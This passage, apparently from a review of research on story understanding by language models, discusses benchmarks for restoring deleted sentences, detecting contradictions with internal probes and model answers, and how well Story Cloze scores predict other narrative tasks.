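*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) tested models on writing one to three sentences that had been deleted from a text. This is similar to ART's writing task, but the gap could be anywhere and the models usually had more context. The benchmark has 9,142 items, of which 3,000 come from ROCStories and the rest from Wikipedia, news articles and short stories written to accompany photographs. For a ROCStories item, a model might receive the first two sentences and the last, and have to write the two in between.

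With moderately detailed instructions, 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters averaged 3.80 out of 5. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers on fluency, faithfulness to the context, connection to the text before and after, consistency and informativeness. Asking the ten largest models to reason step by step before answering made almost no difference, with an average of 3.82. Asking them to consider alternative events lowered the average to 3.65, perhaps because it drew them away from the given story.

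Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest models, got the highest score under any of the instructions, 4.02. Llama-3.3-70B, which is 35 times its size, never scored above 3.71. Hossain and colleagues conclude that size doesn't guarantee quality, but the result may be due to the judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of two human annotators on 300 examples, low enough that the ratings could still favor a certain style. When the researchers tried a second AI judge on four models, it reversed the result of one of the two comparisons.

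The models are hard to compare with people because Hossain and colleagues' main results include no rating for the deleted sentences, which people wrote. The models would be clearly behind if those sentences averaged 4.5, but level if they averaged 3.8. The lower average is plausible, since ROCStories writers had to be brief and the judge gives higher ratings to informative answers.

Comparisons within the benchmark are safer. For ROCStories, GPT-4.1-mini gave more than 4 points to 67% of the passages that models wrote for the middle of a story, 63% of those for the beginning and 54% of those for the end. With reasoning instructions, the figures for middles and beginnings rose to 73% and 69%, but the figure for endings rose only to 55%. Endings were therefore the hardest of the three to write, which casts doubt on inferring writing ability from a test of choosing an ending. The rating scale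 may be partly responsible, because an ending has no later text to connect to, but the models did better on beginnings, which have no earlier text.

Hossain and colleagues also found that very poor answers were concentrated in texts of five or six sentences, where up to 16% scored below 2, compared with under 2% in texts of 11 sentences or more. They attribute this to a lack of context, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ROCStories and the photograph stories both average five sentences and the models did much worse on the photograph stories. For missing beginnings, 63% of ROCStories answers scored above 4, compared with 45% for the photograph stories and 68% for news articles. Stories written around a series of pictures may be hard to follow without the pictures.

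These models may have been trained on ROCStories, but fewer than 0.15% of all answers closely matched the missing text, so direct copying is unlikely to explain the scores.

### Noticing a contradiction

A model that follows a story should notice when the story stops making sense. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues tested this in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) with 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on human readers. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger, but only one version has established earlier that she is a vegetarian. In another, Tim puts on old faded jeans to go out, which is odd only in the version where he is going to a formal restaurant.

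The critical sentence is identical in both versions of a story, so you need the context to tell whether the story is coherent. This design secures the first premise better than any filter has. Checking each sentence only against the one before it would also miss the conflict, because the conflicting fact comes earlier than that.

The researchers looked for signs of the contradiction inside six open models as well as in their answers. They measured the probability each model assigned to the critical sentence, and all six assigned it a lower probability in the incoherent version. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier based on a model's internal numbers, to tell the two versions apart, and applied it right after the critical sentence and again at the end of the story. They also asked the models whether the stories were coherent. Guessing would score 50% on each measure.

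| Model | Probe after the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

Every model's answers were less accurate than the probe that read its internal state at the critical sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B rated the coherent stories 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The last two models in the table reason in writing before answering, but this didn't reliably help. Qwen3-8B sometimes flagged ordinary details as problems, such as a character who goes for walks also doing other exercise.

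De Langis and colleagues suggest that models may lose track of a contradiction by the end of the story, which fits the drop in the middle column. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered more accurately than the probe did at the end of the story. They must have used information that the probe didn't find there, perhaps from the earlier text, which transformer models can still access while answering.

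The gap between internal signals and answers may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers gave the probe an advantage by training it on labelled examples and specifying where to look. The probe may also have detected surprise rather than contradiction, since a twist in a good story is improbable but not incoherent. Separating the two would require stories with surprising but possible events, which the researchers acknowledge their set lacks. With only 50 stories, a score of 85% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

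The models were better at detecting conflicts with a setting, such as Tim's jeans, than conflicts with a character, such as Mary's burger. Human readers spent about the same time on the critical sentence in both cases. What people wear to formal restaurants is general knowledge, but readers can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. So these models seem to have been better at applying general knowledge than at keeping track of the facts of a particular story. A Story Cloze score combines items of both kinds, so it can't show this difference.

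### Whether Story Cloze scores predict the rest

None of the three studies from 2025 and 2026 shows small models matching people on a whole task. On TimeTravel, the models matched people on completeness but did worse on logic and overall quality. The infilling and incoherence studies didn't give people the same test. The largest model in any of the three studies had 72 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested a leading proprietary model as a reader or writer, so they don't show whether the best current systems fall short of people.

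The studies also don't report Story Cloze scores, so we have to piece together a comparison. Llama-3.1-8B appears in all three, and Liu and colleagues tested it on XStoryCloze:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an ending in English | 85.0% | 50% by guessing |
| Separating coherent from incoherent stories by the probability of the critical sentence | 88.0% | 50% by guessing |
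| Saying whether a story is coherent | 59.4% | 50% by guessing |
| Restoring missing sentences | 3.93 out of 5 | 3.80, average of 20 models |
| Retelling a story after a change | 2.08 out of 3 | 2.81 for people |

The first two results are close because in both, the researchers took the answer from the probabilities that the model gives to a sentence. The third result comes from the same stories as the second, but the model had to state a judgement, and it did little better than guessing. A zero-shot Story Cloze score may therefore be a fair guide to whether a model gives a sensible continuation a higher probability, but a poor guide to whether it can recognise a problem when asked. All three results are for one model, and Liu and colleagues may have used a different version from the instruction-tuned one in the other studies.

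Results from Gemma-2-2B are a little more evidence against using Story Cloze scores to predict how well a model infills stories. Gemma scored 82.7% on XStoryCloze, slightly less than Llama. In the infilling study, Llama did better under three of the five levels of instruction and Gemma under the other two, so the wording of the prompt mattered more than the difference in Story Cloze scores.

An earlier test, from *It's not Rocket Science* (Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz, 2021), has the same format but harder language. Each passage ends with an idiom or a simile, and the system chooses between two continuations. In one passage, a boxer says he made a thousand dollars by deliberately losing a fight, and a gangster laughs and calls it "chicken feed". The right continuation is that he should hold out for more next time, and the wrong one is that he earned more by losing than he could have by fighting.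 GPT-3, which had scored 83% to 88% on the Story Cloze Test, did poorly here without fine-tuning. Its ability to choose an ending evidently didn't carry over to stories that depend on a figurative phrase.

Models fine-tuned on these passages were 10 points behind people at choosing a continuation for idioms and 14.6 points behind for similes. When they had to write the continuation, the gaps were 24 and 28 points. Lucky guesses halve differences in a two-way choice, so the gaps in choosing become 20 and 29 points after allowing for guessing. These are nearly the same as the gaps in writing, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call striking. As with ART, the move from choosing to writing doesn't seem to have exposed a separate weakness. The unfamiliar kind of language hurt GPT-3's performance.

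TimeTravel would allow a much better comparison, because Qin and colleagues built its test set on the 1,871 stories in the Story Cloze test set. Researchers could give several models both tasks and check whether, on the same story, the models that choose the right ending also write better retellings. The comparison has to be made within each story because some stories are easier for every model. If the models that chose correctly did not write better retellings, the two-way choice would be weak evidence of whether a model knows which events depend on which.
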